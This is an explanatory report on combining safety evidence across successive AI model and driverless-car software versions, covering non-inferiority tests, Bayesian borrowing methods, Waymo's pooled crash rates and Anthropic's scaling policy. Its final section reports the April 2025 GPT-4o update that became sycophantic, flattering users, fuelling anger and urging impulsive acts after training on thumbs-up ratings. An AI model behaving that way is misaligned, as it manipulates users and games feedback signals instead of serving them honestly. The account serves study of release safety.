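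The table applies the three questions to five kinds of change. "Combine" assumes that use has stayed comparable, and the last column gives reasons it might not have.

| Change | Encouraging self-harm | Deleting a user's files | Dangerous help with biology | How use might change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Bridging test | Bridging test with the same tools and permissions | Bridging test | People give it harder tasks |
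| Further training for a friendlier tone | Keep separate unless a large bridging test passes | Bridging test | Bridging test | More personal conversations |
| Prompt edit that shortens answers | Bridging test, because short answers may omit crisis advice | Bridging test, because the model may skip warnings | Small bridging test | Users ask more follow-up questions |
| Retrained biology filter | Combine, unless the filter also redirects these conversations | Combine, with the same exception | Start a new record | Biologists return with questions it used to block |
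| Repair to image encoding | Combine text-only conversations | Bridging test if the model works from screenshots | Combine text-only conversations | Users send more pictures |

These are starting points, and the details of a change could overturn any of them. If the analyst combines versions and later incidents cluster in one of them, the analyst should separate them again. Even when versions are kept separate, the older data can still inform the new estimate with less than full weight.

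### How a bridging test works

A small test can miss a large difference between two versions, so the lack of a statistically significant difference is weak grounds for combining their data. Suppose each version fails on 5 of 500 prompts. The observed rates are the same, but with so few failures the new version's true failure rate could easily be twice the old one's. A developer that wanted to combine data from every version could run only 500 prompts after each change and would rarely find a significant difference.

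A non-inferiority test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the new version is worse than the old one by at least a chosen margin. The developer sets this margin beforehand as the largest worsening it is prepared to accept. The new version passes only if the data make the assumption implausible.

Suppose the developer replays 20,000 prompts on each version. The old version fails on 200 of them (1.0%) and the new one on 220 (1.1%), so the observed worsening is 0.1 percentage points. Its standard error is

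√(0.010 × 0.990 / 20,000 + 0.011 × 0.989 / 20,000) = 0.00102, or 0.102 points.

The one-sided 95% upper bound on the worsening is 1.645 standard errors above the observed value:

0.1 + 1.645 × 0.102 ≈ 0.27 points.

The new version passes if the margin is 0.3 points and fails if it is 0.2. An ordinary significance test would have shown only that the difference was not significant. Failing at 0.2 means that 20,000 prompts were too few to rule out a worsening of that size, but it doesn't prove that the new version is worse.

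The calculation treats the two sets of failures as unrelated, which is too pessimistic if both versions answered the same prompts. Suppose 150 prompts made both versions fail, 50 only the old one and 70 only the new one. The shared failures cancel out, so the standard error falls to about √(50 + 70) / 20,000, or 0.055 points, and the upper bound falls to 0.19. The new version then passes at either margin. Using the same prompts for both versions is therefore very useful, though the developer should choose the method of analysis before seeing the results.

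Smaller margins need much larger tests. If both versions fail 1.0% of the time, a test needs about 14,000 unrelated prompts per version to have an 80% chance of passing at a margin of 0.3 percentage points, 31,000 at 0.2 and 122,000 at 0.1. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) similarly notes that showing non-inferiority takes fewer miles when the difference in performance is larger. Waymo's 6.1 million miles with trained operators were enough to detect moderate-to-large differences in low-severity collisions, which are far more common than serious ones.

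Chishti and colleagues set their thresholds by intuition and leave open both how to choose a threshold and how many runs are enough. Once someone has chosen a threshold, they can use statistics to work out the number of runs. Choosing the margin, however, requires a judgement about harm. A margin of 0.3 percentage points on a failure rate of 1.0% allows the new version to fail up to 30% more often. If the live system causes ten incidents of this kind a month, and incidents rise in proportion to test failures, that could mean three more incidents a month. Somebody should justify the margin before the test begins, because anyone who has already seen an upper bound of 0.27 points may be inclined to accept 0.3 as reasonable.

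If an unchanged version has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, one per hazard, its chance of passing all ten is only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. A developer that required all ten passes would therefore discard its old data 89% of the time, even though the version hadn't changed. Deciding hazard by hazard avoids this, because a failure on one hazard is not evidence against combining the data on the other nine.

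A test can also measure the wrong outcome. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs each candidate release through a set of simulated scenarios and checks whether the results for collisions and serious injuries meet acceptance criteria. Waymo uses other tests too, but a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone would pass this one. A bridging test for that hazard has to include stopped school buses and count illegal passes.

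When a hazard is very rare, the developer has to test with difficult prompts, because ordinary ones would produce almost no failures. The developer then has to assume that versions that behave alike on difficult prompts also behave alike in live use. This is plausible but far from certain, as the gap between OpenAI's test and live results on self-harm for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests. Similar results on difficult prompts support combining the versions' data, but live incidents should count for more once there are enough of them.

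### Small losses that add up

If a developer compares each version only with the previous one, the incident rate can rise a lot over many releases even though every release passes. Suppose the margin allows each release to have an incident rate up to 10% higher than the one before. After ten releases, the rate could be 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times what it was at the start, so a hazard that began at 10 incidents per million conversations could reach 26.

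Small changes between successive versions can add up, which matters for combining data as well as for approving releases. Even if each version is close enough to the next, version 1 may not be close enough to version 10. Before combining data from ten versions, the analyst should compare the first directly with the last, and preferably compare each version with one fixed reference. The natural reference is the version whose record supports the current safety claim. If the limit is a 25% worsening from that reference, two successive worsenings of 10% are acceptable (21% in total), but a third is not (33%).

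Some vehicle safety rules already depend on such a comparison. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be safer than "existing or previous systems". This wording doesn't specify which system to compare against. If a company always chose its latest release and allowed some margin for statistical error, safety could still decline gradually over many releases. Another principle in the same paper, positive risk balance, avoids this by comparing an automated vehicle with a state-of-the-art car driven by a human. The US Food and Drug Administration has its own rule about which version of a medical device to compare against.

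The reference should not stay fixed forever, since a developer that has halved its incident rate shouldn't be free to double it again. The reference can reasonably move to a newer version that has proved safer, but moving it to one that is merely within the margin would restart the drift.

A fixed reference also has to remain available, which is a problem for business customers when the provider retires a model. The customer can save the old model's responses to a fixed set of prompts and have its current reviewers grade them alongside the new ones. This works for single answers but less well for agents and long conversations, where the next message depends on what the model has just done.

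### When Anthropic calls for a new analysis

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary and covers catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping with biological weapons or committing sabotage. It does not cover evidence about self-harm or deleted files. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model publicly available on a date shortly before publication. The policy does not require a full new risk analysis for each release.

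Two events call for a separate analysis between reports. The first is when Anthropic publicly releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analyzed in public. The second is when it finds that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated AI research than those models. In the second case, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis.

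The company expects to analyze similar models together and justify each grouping, so earlier evidence can carry over. This is sensible for models that differ slightly, but the policy sets no margin or test for similarity. The word "significantly" is equally open to interpretation. Abraham and Bucknall made the same criticism of governance frameworks in general, and Zhou also says that regulated software may need reassessment if its behavior "shifts significantly". A non-inferiority margin for each hazard would define "significantly".

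For public releases, the trigger is greater capability, but a model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable. If further training made Claude more willing to answer dangerous biology questions but no better at biology, this trigger would not apply, and the next Risk Report might be months away. Under a separate rule for safeguards, Anthropic promises to keep to those it has described or to report noteworthy changes, and says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk.

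The trigger could also allow drift. A system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, can count as a public analysis. If Anthropic analyzes every new model in one, each is added to the group that the next has to exceed, and modest gains could add up without any single one being "significant". The regular Risk Reports limit this problem because they assess the absolute risk remaining after safeguards, not just the change since the last model.

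### Waymo's pooled crash rates

Driverless cars are a good test of these ideas because their software changes often and the companies must report crashes. Waymo's latest figures combine all software releases and cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the San Francisco and Atlanta areas.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
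|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

In a statement on 24 September, Waymo estimated that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. The human rates come from police records for the same areas, adjusted for where in each city Waymo drives and, for injuries, for crashes that people never report. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

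Waymo gives several reasons for pooling its releases. Splitting the miles by release would make each comparison less precise, and recent driving already dominates the total because the fleet has grown. The cars had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to Jang's account of Waymo's disclosures, so roughly a third of the current total dates from the first half of 2026. Waymo also notes that studies of automatic emergency braking often combine several manufacturers' systems. Most importantly, it says that the pooled figures measure the service's overall effect on safety. It determines separately whether a new release is safe enough, by testing every candidate configuration against acceptance criteria.

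The argument about precision is strongest for serious crashes. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had only about three, while human drivers would have had 58. Three crashes are too few to show which of dozens of releases was the most dangerous.

However, the amount of pooling needed depends on the comparison. By the rule of three, Waymo could show that a single release was better than human drivers on serious crashes if it drove about 14 million miles without one (3/0.21), which would take about a month at the fleet's pace in early 2026. To show that the release was no worse than Waymo's own average, it would need about 270 million miles without a serious crash, as many as the cars have driven so far. Waymo may soon be able to compare individual releases with human drivers, but comparisons between releases will still depend on more frequent events or on simulation.

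The school-bus fault is the best argument against relying on the pooled figures. It appeared with one release, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September 2025. The first known event was on 22 September, and Waymo knows of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November. It installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles. No collisions occurred, so even a perfectly accurate crash rate for that release would not have revealed the fault. Waymo's engineers identified it while analyzing a rise in one kind of event, its cars passing school buses with the stop arm out.

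Combining data across releases could make a fault that causes crashes hard to detect. If one release had 50% more injury crashes than usual over 20 million miles, the rate across all releases would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.70 per million miles.

Other recalls have also applied only to certain releases. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers only software released before 7 November 2024, so miles driven with later releases do not count as exposure to that fault.

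The effect of a fix also needs checking. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had occurred after Waymo finished installing the fix. That does not prove that the fix failed. The faulty release was in broad use for about two months, while almost a year has passed since then and the fleet has been larger, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if their rate had dropped sharply. But it would be unwise to assume that the later releases are free of the hazard just because Waymo designed one of them to remove it.

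Outsiders can't determine from public data which versions' evidence can be combined. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo voluntarily publishes its miles by city. Jang wanted to treat each software release as a sudden change in risk, but found only three version labels in 648 crash reports, and one of them accounted for about 99% of the crashes. Without the miles for each version, outsiders can't tell whether the software with that label was the most dangerous or just drove the most.

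## Estimating a new version's incident rate with data from earlier ones

Partial pooling uses data from earlier versions to estimate a new version's incident rate, but gives that data less than full weight. The choice of weight matters most when the new version has had little use. Suppose a chatbot has had five versions, and the incident counts for one hazard already account for differences in use, detection and reporting.

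| Version | Incidents | Conversations (millions) | Incidents per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 10.0 |

The first four versions had 30 incidents in 8 million conversations, or 3.75 per million. The fifth version's underlying rate may be almost three times as high, or it may be no different and the version had more incidents early on by chance.

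### No pooling and full pooling

If every conversation has the same small chance of an incident, and conversations don't affect one another, the number of incidents follows a Poisson distribution. With a rate of λ incidents per million and t million conversations, the probability of exactly y incidents is

P(y) = e^(−λt) × (λt)^y / y!

If the fifth version's true rate were 4 per million, it would average 2 incidents in half a million conversations, and the chance of exactly 5 would be 3.6%. At 10 per million, it would average 5, and the chance of exactly 5 would be 17.5%. Five incidents are about five times as likely at the higher rate, which is far from conclusive evidence for it.

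The fifth version's own data, with five incidents, give an estimated rate of 10 per million and a 95% interval from 3.2 to 23. If the true rate were 3.2 per million, there would be only a 2.5% chance of five or more incidents, and if it were 23 per million, there would be only a 2.5% chance of five or fewer. The interval is too narrow if incidents cluster, for example because one distressed user accounts for three of the five.

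To bring in the old data, analysts usually turn to Bayesian statistics. They describe what they know about the rate before seeing the new data as a probability distribution, the prior, and then update it to get the posterior. For Poisson counts, the convenient prior is a gamma distribution. Gamma(a, b) has a mean of a/b and a standard deviation of √a/b, and represents roughly as much knowledge as an analyst would get from a incidents in b million conversations. Updating it only takes addition. After y incidents in t million conversations,

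Gamma(a, b) becomes Gamma(a + y, b + t).

The record of the first four versions corresponds to Gamma(30, 8). Full pooling uses this distribution as the prior for the fifth version. The posterior is then Gamma(35, 8.5), which has a mean of 4.1 incidents per million conversations and a 95% interval from 2.9 to 5.6. The fifth version's observed rate of 10 per million is far outside this interval because the earlier versions supply 94% of the conversations.

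### Giving old data a fixed weight

Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, because a new trial often resembles earlier ones. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, which gives the example of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections. The main analysis of Rebyota's final trial formally included data from an earlier trial, and the FDA approved the product in 2022.

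One of the standard tools is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, explain how it works. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data, viewed as a function of the unknown rate. The analyst raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1. For 30 incidents in 8 million conversations, the likelihood is proportional to λ³⁰ × e^(−8λ). With a₀ = 1/4 it becomes λ^7.5 × e^(−2λ), as if the old versions had had 7.5 incidents in 2 million conversations. The estimate for the fifth version is then

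(5 + 7.5) / (0.5 + 2) = 5.0 per million.

Other weights give the following results.

| Weight on old data | Old conversations, after weighting (millions) | Estimate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 3.2–23 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 6.2 | 2.7–11 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 5.0 | 2.6–8.1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.4 | 2.7–6.6 |
| 1 | 8 | 4.1 | 2.9–5.6 |

Even a weight of one tenth cuts the estimate from 10 to 6.2, because a tenth of the old data is still more than the new version has. The same weight also has more effect as the history grows. After twenty old versions like the first four, a weight of a quarter would bring in 10 million conversations, twenty times the new version's own. It is therefore better to cap the number of borrowed conversations, say at 2 million, than to keep the same weight for years.

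An analyst can also give each old version its own weight, as *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes for past trials. An analyst who trusts recent versions more might weight the four versions 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, from oldest to newest. Here that only moves the estimate from 5.0 to 5.1, because the old versions have such similar incident rates.

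The power prior doesn't include a rule for choosing the weight on the old data. According to *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026), how to choose it has been an open question since the method was introduced. The analyst can treat the weight as another unknown and estimate it from the data. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) proves that this approach can discard the old data completely but can never pool the old and new data completely, even if both data sets are very large and agree. For safety data, relying too little on the old data is probably better than relying on it too much.

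Borrowing also has a limitation that no choice of weight removes. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* concludes that outside data typically can't improve a trial's chance of detecting a real effect if the trial must also strictly limit false positives. For a developer, a false positive would be declaring a dangerous version safe. If the developer must keep the chance of this error below 5% however much the new version differs from the old ones, earlier data typically won't help it approve safe versions sooner. Earlier data can help only if the developer assumes that the new version is somewhat similar to the old ones.

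### Estimating the weight from past differences

A hierarchical model bases the weight on how much past versions differed from one another. It assumes that each version has its own rate, and that all the rates come from a common distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. If that distribution is a gamma, the estimate for a version with y incidents in t million conversations is

B × μ + (1 − B) × y/t, where B = μ / (μ + τ²t).

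The result is a weighted average of the general rate and the version's own rate. The FDA also describes hierarchical estimates as weighted averages, and mentions a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide in which they helped compare the drug's effects across four regions. The weight on the general rate, B, is large when past versions had similar rates (small τ) or the new version has had little use (small t). With μ at 3.75, the fifth version's estimate depends on τ as follows.

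| Standard deviation between versions, τ (per million) | Weight on the general rate | Estimate for version 5 (per million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 4.0 |
| 1 | 88% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 65% | 5.9 |
| 4 | 32% | 8.0 |

The analyst can estimate τ by comparing the spread of the old counts with the spread that chance would produce. In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean, so four identical versions averaging 7.5 incidents should have a variance of about 7.5. The old counts of 8, 6, 7 and 9 have a variance of only 1.7, so there is no evidence of real differences between the versions. The simplest estimate of τ is therefore zero, which amounts to full pooling. If the counts had been 2, 14, 3 and 11, the total would still be 30, but the variance would be 35. The excess over chance would imply a τ of about 2.6 per million, and the fifth version's estimate would be 6.7.

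This is a serious weakness for safety work. The more alike the first four versions were, the more the statistical model attributes the fifth version's incidents to chance, even though the fifth may be the first to have had a risky kind of training. Four uneventful prompt edits are very little evidence of how a new AI model will behave.

Allowing for uncertainty about τ does not help much. With μ fixed at 3.75, the four old counts are about half as probable if τ is 1 as if τ is 0, so they are compatible with moderate differences between versions. But an analyst who initially considered τ values of 0, 1 and 2 equally plausible would still estimate only 4.2 for the fifth version.

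Data from old versions can also make the estimate too high. *Nonparametric Bayesian approach for dynamic borrowing of historical control data* (2024) points out that a few unusual past data sets shift the overall mean, which also shifts the current estimate. One dangerous old version could therefore make a safe new one look worse than it is.

Hierarchical models are most trustworthy when there have been many past versions, some of them bad, and the latest change is of the same kind as the earlier ones. A company that has made sixty prompt edits could reasonably use a hierarchical model to judge the sixty-first.

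### Robust mixtures

A robust mixture prior allows for the possibility that the old data are irrelevant. It combines a prior based on those data with a deliberately vague one. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets the two priors as competing models, one that borrows from the old data and one that ignores them. The more skeptical the analyst is about borrowing, the more weight they give the vague prior.

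For the fifth version, suppose the analyst puts half the weight on Gamma(30, 8) and half on Gamma(1, 0.25). The second has a mean of 4 incidents per million conversations, close to the old versions' rate, but it carries only as much information as one incident in 250,000 conversations.

1. Update each prior separately. Gamma(30, 8) becomes Gamma(35, 8.5), with a mean of 4.1. Gamma(1, 0.25) becomes Gamma(6, 0.75), with a mean of 8.0.
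2. Work out how probable five incidents were under each prior. For Gamma(a, b), the probability is

   m = Γ(a + y) / (Γ(a) × y!) × (b / (b + t))^a × (t / (b + t))^y,

   where Γ extends the factorial to all positive numbers. This gives 0.032 for the prior based on old data and 0.044 for the vague one.
3. Update the weights in proportion to these probabilities. The old data's share falls from 50% to 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.044), or 42%.

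The estimate is 0.42 × 4.1 + 0.58 × 8.0 = 6.4 per million, with a 95% interval from about 2.9 to 14.

The weight changes little because five incidents aren't much evidence. If the fifth version continues at the same rate to 20 incidents in 2 million conversations, the old data's share drops to about 3%, and the methods diverge.

| Method | Estimate after 5 incidents in 0.5 million | Estimate after 20 incidents in 2 million |
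|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Robust mixture | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| Power prior, weight 0.25 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| Full pooling | 4.1 | 5.0 |

By then the fifth version has had as much use as each earlier version and almost three times their average number of incidents. The full-pooling estimate of its incident rate is still only about half the observed rate, while the mixture estimate now gives almost no weight to data from the earlier versions.

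*On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) shows the same problem using a trial of secukinumab, an antibody drug. Data on 179 placebo patients from eight earlier trials suggested that about a quarter would respond. In the actual trial, one of six placebo patients responded, which fits. If four of the six (67%) had responded instead, the estimated response rate without a vague component would have been 31%, with an interval from 19% to 44%.

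Making the vague prior vaguer is not always more cautious. Suppose the analyst replaced Gamma(1, 0.25) with Gamma(1, 0.001), which has a mean of 1,000 incidents per million. That prior puts most of its probability on very high rates, so five incidents in half a million conversations would be very improbable under it. The old data's share would therefore rise to 94%, and the estimate would fall to 4.6. The vague prior should cover only the rates that a bad version might plausibly have.

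### When the new version is supposed to be better

Developers usually believe that a new version is at least as safe as the one it replaces. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how far that belief justifies using an old system's good record as evidence that the new one is reliable. They had in mind systems such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, and measured reliability by the probability of failing on a random demand.

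Their approach, conservative Bayesian inference, doesn't require a complete prior. The assessor states a few beliefs, and the method finds the worst prediction that is consistent with them. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse than the old. Both beliefs are true with a probability of at least 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89, and the new system then fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The assessor has said nothing about the remaining 11%, so in the worst case the new system always fails there. Before any testing, the worst-case expected failure probability is

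0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 = 0.111.

If the assessor were certain that the new system was no worse than the old one, the worst case would be 0.011, so a 10% doubt about this makes the worst case ten times as high. If the assessor had no doubt about the old system either, the worst case would be 0.001.

Testing the new system soon removes most of this pessimism. With the original doubts, 10 tests without a failure reduce the worst case to 0.005, and 1,000 reduce it to just above 0.001. Further tests barely lower it, because the stated beliefs allow for both systems failing on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands, so the worst case can't fall below 0.001.

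To get past this floor, the assessor has to say how likely the old system is to be much better than 1 in 1,000. If the assessor also believes there is a 50% chance that it has no faults at all, 10,000 clean tests reduce the worst case to about 0.00004. That belief may be reasonable for a simple shutdown program, but it is hard to defend for a chatbot unless the hazard is impossible, for example because the system has no tool for sending email.

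Littlewood and colleagues also found that using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one gives too optimistic a result after failure-free tests. An assessor who is certain that the new system is better might choose this prior, thinking that it understates the improvement. In one of the paper's examples, the old system's expected failure probability is about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 failure-free tests of the new system, the calculation with the old system's prior gives about 0.9 failures per 100,000 demands, but the worst case consistent with being certain of an improvement is 2.6.

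An improvement might turn a bad system into a mediocre one. Testing would almost certainly have exposed the bad system, but the mediocre one has a fair chance of passing every test and then failing in use. For this reason, using Gamma(30, 8) as the prior for a new chatbot version with a clean record isn't cautious, even if the developer is sure that the update helped.

A longer failure-free record for the old version can make the new one harder to approve. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) considers a target of one failure per 100 million uses, close to the rate of fatal accidents per mile for human drivers in the United States. Without data from an earlier version, a system needs 75.5 million failure-free uses for 95% confidence that it meets the target, given a 90% prior belief that its developers achieved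 a much stricter goal. Failure-free use of an earlier version at first reduces this number, in some cases to zero. But as the earlier version accumulates more failure-free uses, the number rises again without limit.

The better the old version proves to be, the easier it is for the new one to be worse. If the assessor is 95% sure that the new version is no worse, the remaining 5% probability could all fall on the case where the old version is nearly perfect and the new one narrowly misses the target. None of the sets of beliefs in the paper rules this out.

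How confident a developer can be that a new version is safer depends on what changed. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding a safety monitor that can only prevent failures, so the new system fails only where the old one would have. A filter that can only block a chatbot's answers comes close to meeting this condition for hazards such as dangerous biology advice. Further training can introduce new failures, as OpenAI found when it had to withdraw its updated o4-mini snapshot.

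### Why reliability growth models don't fit

Software engineers have long used another method to learn from earlier versions. Inoue and Yamada, in *On MTBF Estimation Based on a Change-Point Model for Software Reliability Assessment*, describe reliability growth models as one of the established mathematical tools for assessing software. In a common form, a program starts with N faults, and engineers remove each one when it causes a failure, without adding any. If k measures how quickly faults come to light, the expected number of failures by time t is

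N × (1 − e^(−kt)),

and the failure rate falls steadily toward zero.

An update to an AI system can introduce new faults as well as remove old ones. Further training to stop one kind of harmful answer may alter the weights that produce all its other answers. Many updates add tools, change the personality or replace the model rather than repair faults. Salako and colleagues note that even in ordinary software, bug fixes sometimes introduce new bugs.

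Assuming steady improvement can also make the estimate too low. If each version were 10% safer than the one before, starting from 4 incidents per million, the fifth would have a rate of 2.6. A model built on that assumption would attribute even more of the fifth version's incidents to chance than full pooling does.

The number of faults fixed is a poor guide to safety. Zhao recounts a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. A new version with a hundred safety fixes may therefore be hardly any safer than the one before it.

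Inoue and Yamada use a more flexible model, in which the pattern of failures can change partway through. This could help if an AI system's failure pattern changed once or twice. If it changed every week, there would be too few incidents between changes to fit a curve. Growth models may still be useful for the serving software, where faults like Anthropic's routing error are distinct and engineers can repair them individually.

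### Reporting the estimates together

A developer that publishes only one of these estimates hides how much the result depends on data from earlier versions. It should report the raw incident count and exposure for each version, then the separate, pooled and partly pooled estimates. The entry for the fifth version might look like this:

| Estimate for version 5 | Incidents per million | 95% interval | Assumption |
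|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 10.0 | 3.2–23 | Old versions are irrelevant |
| Partly pooled, robust mixture | 6.4 | 2.9–14 | Old versions have an even chance of being relevant |
| Partly pooled, power prior | 5.0 | 2.6–8.1 | Old data count for a quarter |
| Pooled | 4.1 | 2.9–5.6 | All versions have the same rate |

Suppose the operator has promised to stay below 8 incidents per million and requires the top of the 95% interval to be under that limit. The fifth version passes with the pooled estimate and fails with the separate one. If old data get a weight of 0.25, the top of the interval is 8.1 and the version fails, but a weight of 0.3 would lower it to 7.7 and the version would pass. As with the margin of a bridging test, someone who had already seen the results could easily find reasons to prefer 0.3.

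The developer should therefore fix the weights, the list of old versions to include, and the vague prior before the new version goes into use. In a robust mixture, the weight still changes as incidents arrive, but by a formula the developer chose in advance. Salako and colleagues call it "unethical and dangerous" to choose an assumption because it yields the most favorable result.

The developer can also check in advance how often each method would mislead it. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, lists this kind of evaluation among the main things the FDA asks of drug companies in its draft, along with explicit success criteria and well-justified priors. For a version with half a million conversations, the developer can calculate these error rates directly from the Poisson distribution.

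| Method | Chance that a version with a true rate of 10 gets an estimate below 5 | Chance that a version with a true rate of 3.75 gets an estimate above 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 12% | 12% |
| Robust mixture | 27% | 1% |
| Power prior, weight 0.25 | 44% | Under 0.1% |
| Full pooling | 99.8% | Under 0.1% |

Borrowing data from old versions almost eliminates false alarms about ordinary versions, but it makes dangerous ones easier to miss. Full pooling would underestimate a dangerous version's incident rate by more than half nearly every time. If missing a dangerous version is much worse than investigating a harmless one, as it is for encouraging self-harm, it is better to base decisions on the separate estimate or a skeptical mixture. For a minor hazard, or a small prompt edit that has passed a strict bridging test, giving the old data a fixed weight of a quarter may be good enough.

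After the results are in, the developer can show what other weights would have given. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* recommends repeating the analysis with several fixed weights for this purpose. The weight chosen in advance should still determine whether the version passes. A narrow failure like the fifth version's under the power prior doesn't prove that the version is unsafe, so the operator needs either more conversations or a separate test of whether it is worse than its predecessors.

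## Detecting that a new version is less safe

Operators usually have to decide whether to keep a new version long before they can estimate its incident rate precisely, so they put each release through a series of checks, starting with stored test questions and ending with monitoring of every user.

| Check | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test suite | Failures that somebody has written a test for | New kinds of failure, and rare ones |
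| Expert trial | Odd behavior that nobody thought to measure | Anything rare, or slow to develop |
| Small A/B test | Changes in common behavior and in what users prefer | Rare harm, and harm that users enjoy |
| Staged rollout | Faults that depend on real tools, devices and traffic | Harm to groups that get the version later |
| Monitoring in full use | Rare harm, if a detector or a user reports it | Harm that nobody recognizes |

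If a new version turns out to be worse after release, the operator can roll it back, returning users to the earlier one. OpenAI had to do this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o that had passed its tests, an expert trial and an A/B test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes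 together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The combined model then went through review. It generally did well on OpenAI's stored tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy.

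The small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judged these tests by ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and a flattering model may well do better on all of them. A larger A/B test would only have increased confidence in the wrong conclusion. The test also wasn't independent of the training, because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings in both.

OpenAI launched the update because its test results were good, even though a few expert testers were uneasy about it. It later called this "the wrong call". Commenting on OpenAI's account, Willison wrote that the company's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the experts.

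A direct test for sycophancy would have taken little work. For example, if the share of overly agreeable replies rose from 5% to 10%, grading about 340 replies from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. No one was measuring sycophancy, even though it was common enough to find in a small sample.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. Within a week, people had used the name GPT-4o for four states of the system.

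| State | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Old model | Until 24 April, and again from about 29 April |
| New model | 24–25 April to late on 27 April |
| New model with patched prompt | Late on 27 April until the rollback reached the user |
| Mixed traffic during the rollback | 28–29 April |

Traffic was also mixed during the rollout, and the restored model may have run with the patched prompt for a while, which would make a fifth state. Mixed traffic is easy to misread. Suppose the new model with the patched prompt flattered users in 6% of replies and the old model did so in 2%. Halfway through the rollback, the overall rate would be 4%, and an analyst who thought everyone still had the new model would wrongly credit the patch with the drop from 6%.

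### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised more testing before release. In a longer account a few days later, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, so it promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

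OpenAI now publishes safety documents for some quite small updates. Its *Deployment safety* page lists several from October 2026. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the document for that month's update of two existing models, covers mental health, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and deception of users.

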